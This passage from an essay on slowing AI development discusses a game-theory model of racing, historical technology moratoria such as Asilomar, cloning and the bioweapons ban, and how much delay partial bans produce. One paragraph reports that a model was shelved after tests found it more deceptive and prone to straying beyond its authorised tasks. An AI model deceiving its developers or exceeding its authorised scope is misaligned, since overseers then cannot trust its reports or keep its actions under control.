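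The argument is weaker when the competitors fear the technology. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) illustrates this with a game. Two players each have 10 units of wealth. Building a weapon costs 1 unit, and a player who builds one alone takes everything the other has. As in the earlier two-country example, building is the better choice whatever the other player does.

Now suppose there is a probability p that building the weapon destroys everything both players have. If the other player holds back, the expected gain from building is:

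−1 − 10p + 10(1 − p) = 9 − 20p

Building is a player's better choice if p is below 45% when the other player holds back, or below 90% when the other builds. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, so both will hold back if each trusts the other to do so. If the players consider total destruction ten times as bad as losing to a rival, this range starts at about 8% instead of 45%.

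The numbers are invented, and real governments won't agree on the risk. A leader who puts it at 1% will want to race in either version. But the example shows that rivals don't always gain by defecting, and that persuading them of the danger can partly replace inspections.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace argues that restraint is common even for valuable technologies. One of her examples is the pause in genetic research that Kurzweil took as his model for a temporary moratorium. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared the experiments might accidentally create dangerous microbes. Researchers respected the pause. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules but kept a ban on some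 experiments. Within three years, scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

The pause was fairly easy to keep, for reasons that don't apply to AI today. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many depended on public grants, and the scientists expected to resume most of their work soon. Companies had hardly begun to invest.

Human cloning has been off limits for much longer. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about twenty years later, but nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a person. Grace points out that countries avoided human cloning and genetic modification without explicitly agreeing to. Many people find cloning repugnant, and a failed attempt could seriously harm a child. Cloning also offers little reward to someone working in secret. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos whose genes he had edited, and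 he went to prison.

The 1972 ban on biological weapons is an example of restraint that failed. The Soviet Union hid its weapons programme inside institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

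Secret weapons, unlike secret cloning, are still useful to the state that has them. The programme was also easy to hide without inspectors, because the same equipment could produce vaccines or weapons. Advanced AI is similar, because a government could benefit from a secret system and train it on chips that also do harmless work. But AI developers need many chips from a few companies, whereas anyone with the right skills can grow bacteria from a small sample. The defection also supports Baker and colleagues' case for relying on people as well as machines, although it came seventeen years after the treaty.

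Examples of successful restraint are easy to collect, and most need closer study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, lists more than a dozen, but the group has investigated only three: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The main doubt about these cases in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is whether anyone had a strong incentive to go ahead. Much of the benefit would have gone to the public, so no company could expect to earn most of it, whereas AI companies can sell what they make.

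Nuclear power also shows that restraint can have lasting effects. Safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts, so companies built fewer of them and had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. If computing gets cheaper partly because companies learn by making chips, limits on chips could likewise slow the fall in its price.

Restraint can also succeed and still be a mistake. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

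AI has its own recent example of restraint, on a much smaller scale. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November OpenAI released a later model (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026).

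OpenAI therefore withheld a product it could have sold, despite fierce competition. But it didn't stop developing AI, and its customers waited only a month or so longer for a new Astra model. OpenAI also made the decision itself, so the episode is weak evidence about whether governments could make several rivals hold back for years.

### Stopping, delaying and redirecting

Much of the evidence that restraint is futile counts only against stopping a technology forever. Grace's idea of restraint also includes slowing AI in general, moving people and money into safer kinds of work, and halting particular kinds of AI until researchers are confident they are safe. She suspects that people often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

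A ban that many people break can still cause a long delay. Suppose a ban ends four-fifths of the work on a dangerous technology, while the rest continues in secret. If progress is proportional to effort, a step that would have taken two years now takes ten. Progress may depend less on effort, because researchers in a crowded field often duplicate one another's work. If it depends on the square root of effort, the step takes about four and a half years. The ban therefore delays the step by between about two and a half and eight years. A delay of five years would barely show on Kurzweil's chart, but it could give researchers time to develop safeguards.

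The delay may do little good if the people who keep working are the most reckless, or if nobody uses the time. It can also end in a sudden jump in progress if governments ban large training runs but let companies keep making chips. The total computing power of AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so after a three-year ban developers would have nearly sixteen times as much and could quickly make up much of the lost progress. A limit on chip production would avoid most of this jump, though it would cost the industry more.

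Redirecting AI would leave companies free to profit from the permitted work, so they would have less reason to resist or cheat. The biologists at Asilomar did something similar when they kept a few experiments off limits and went ahead with the others. But AI Impacts points out that it is hard to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, and Baker and colleagues consider the technical methods for this the furthest from ready.
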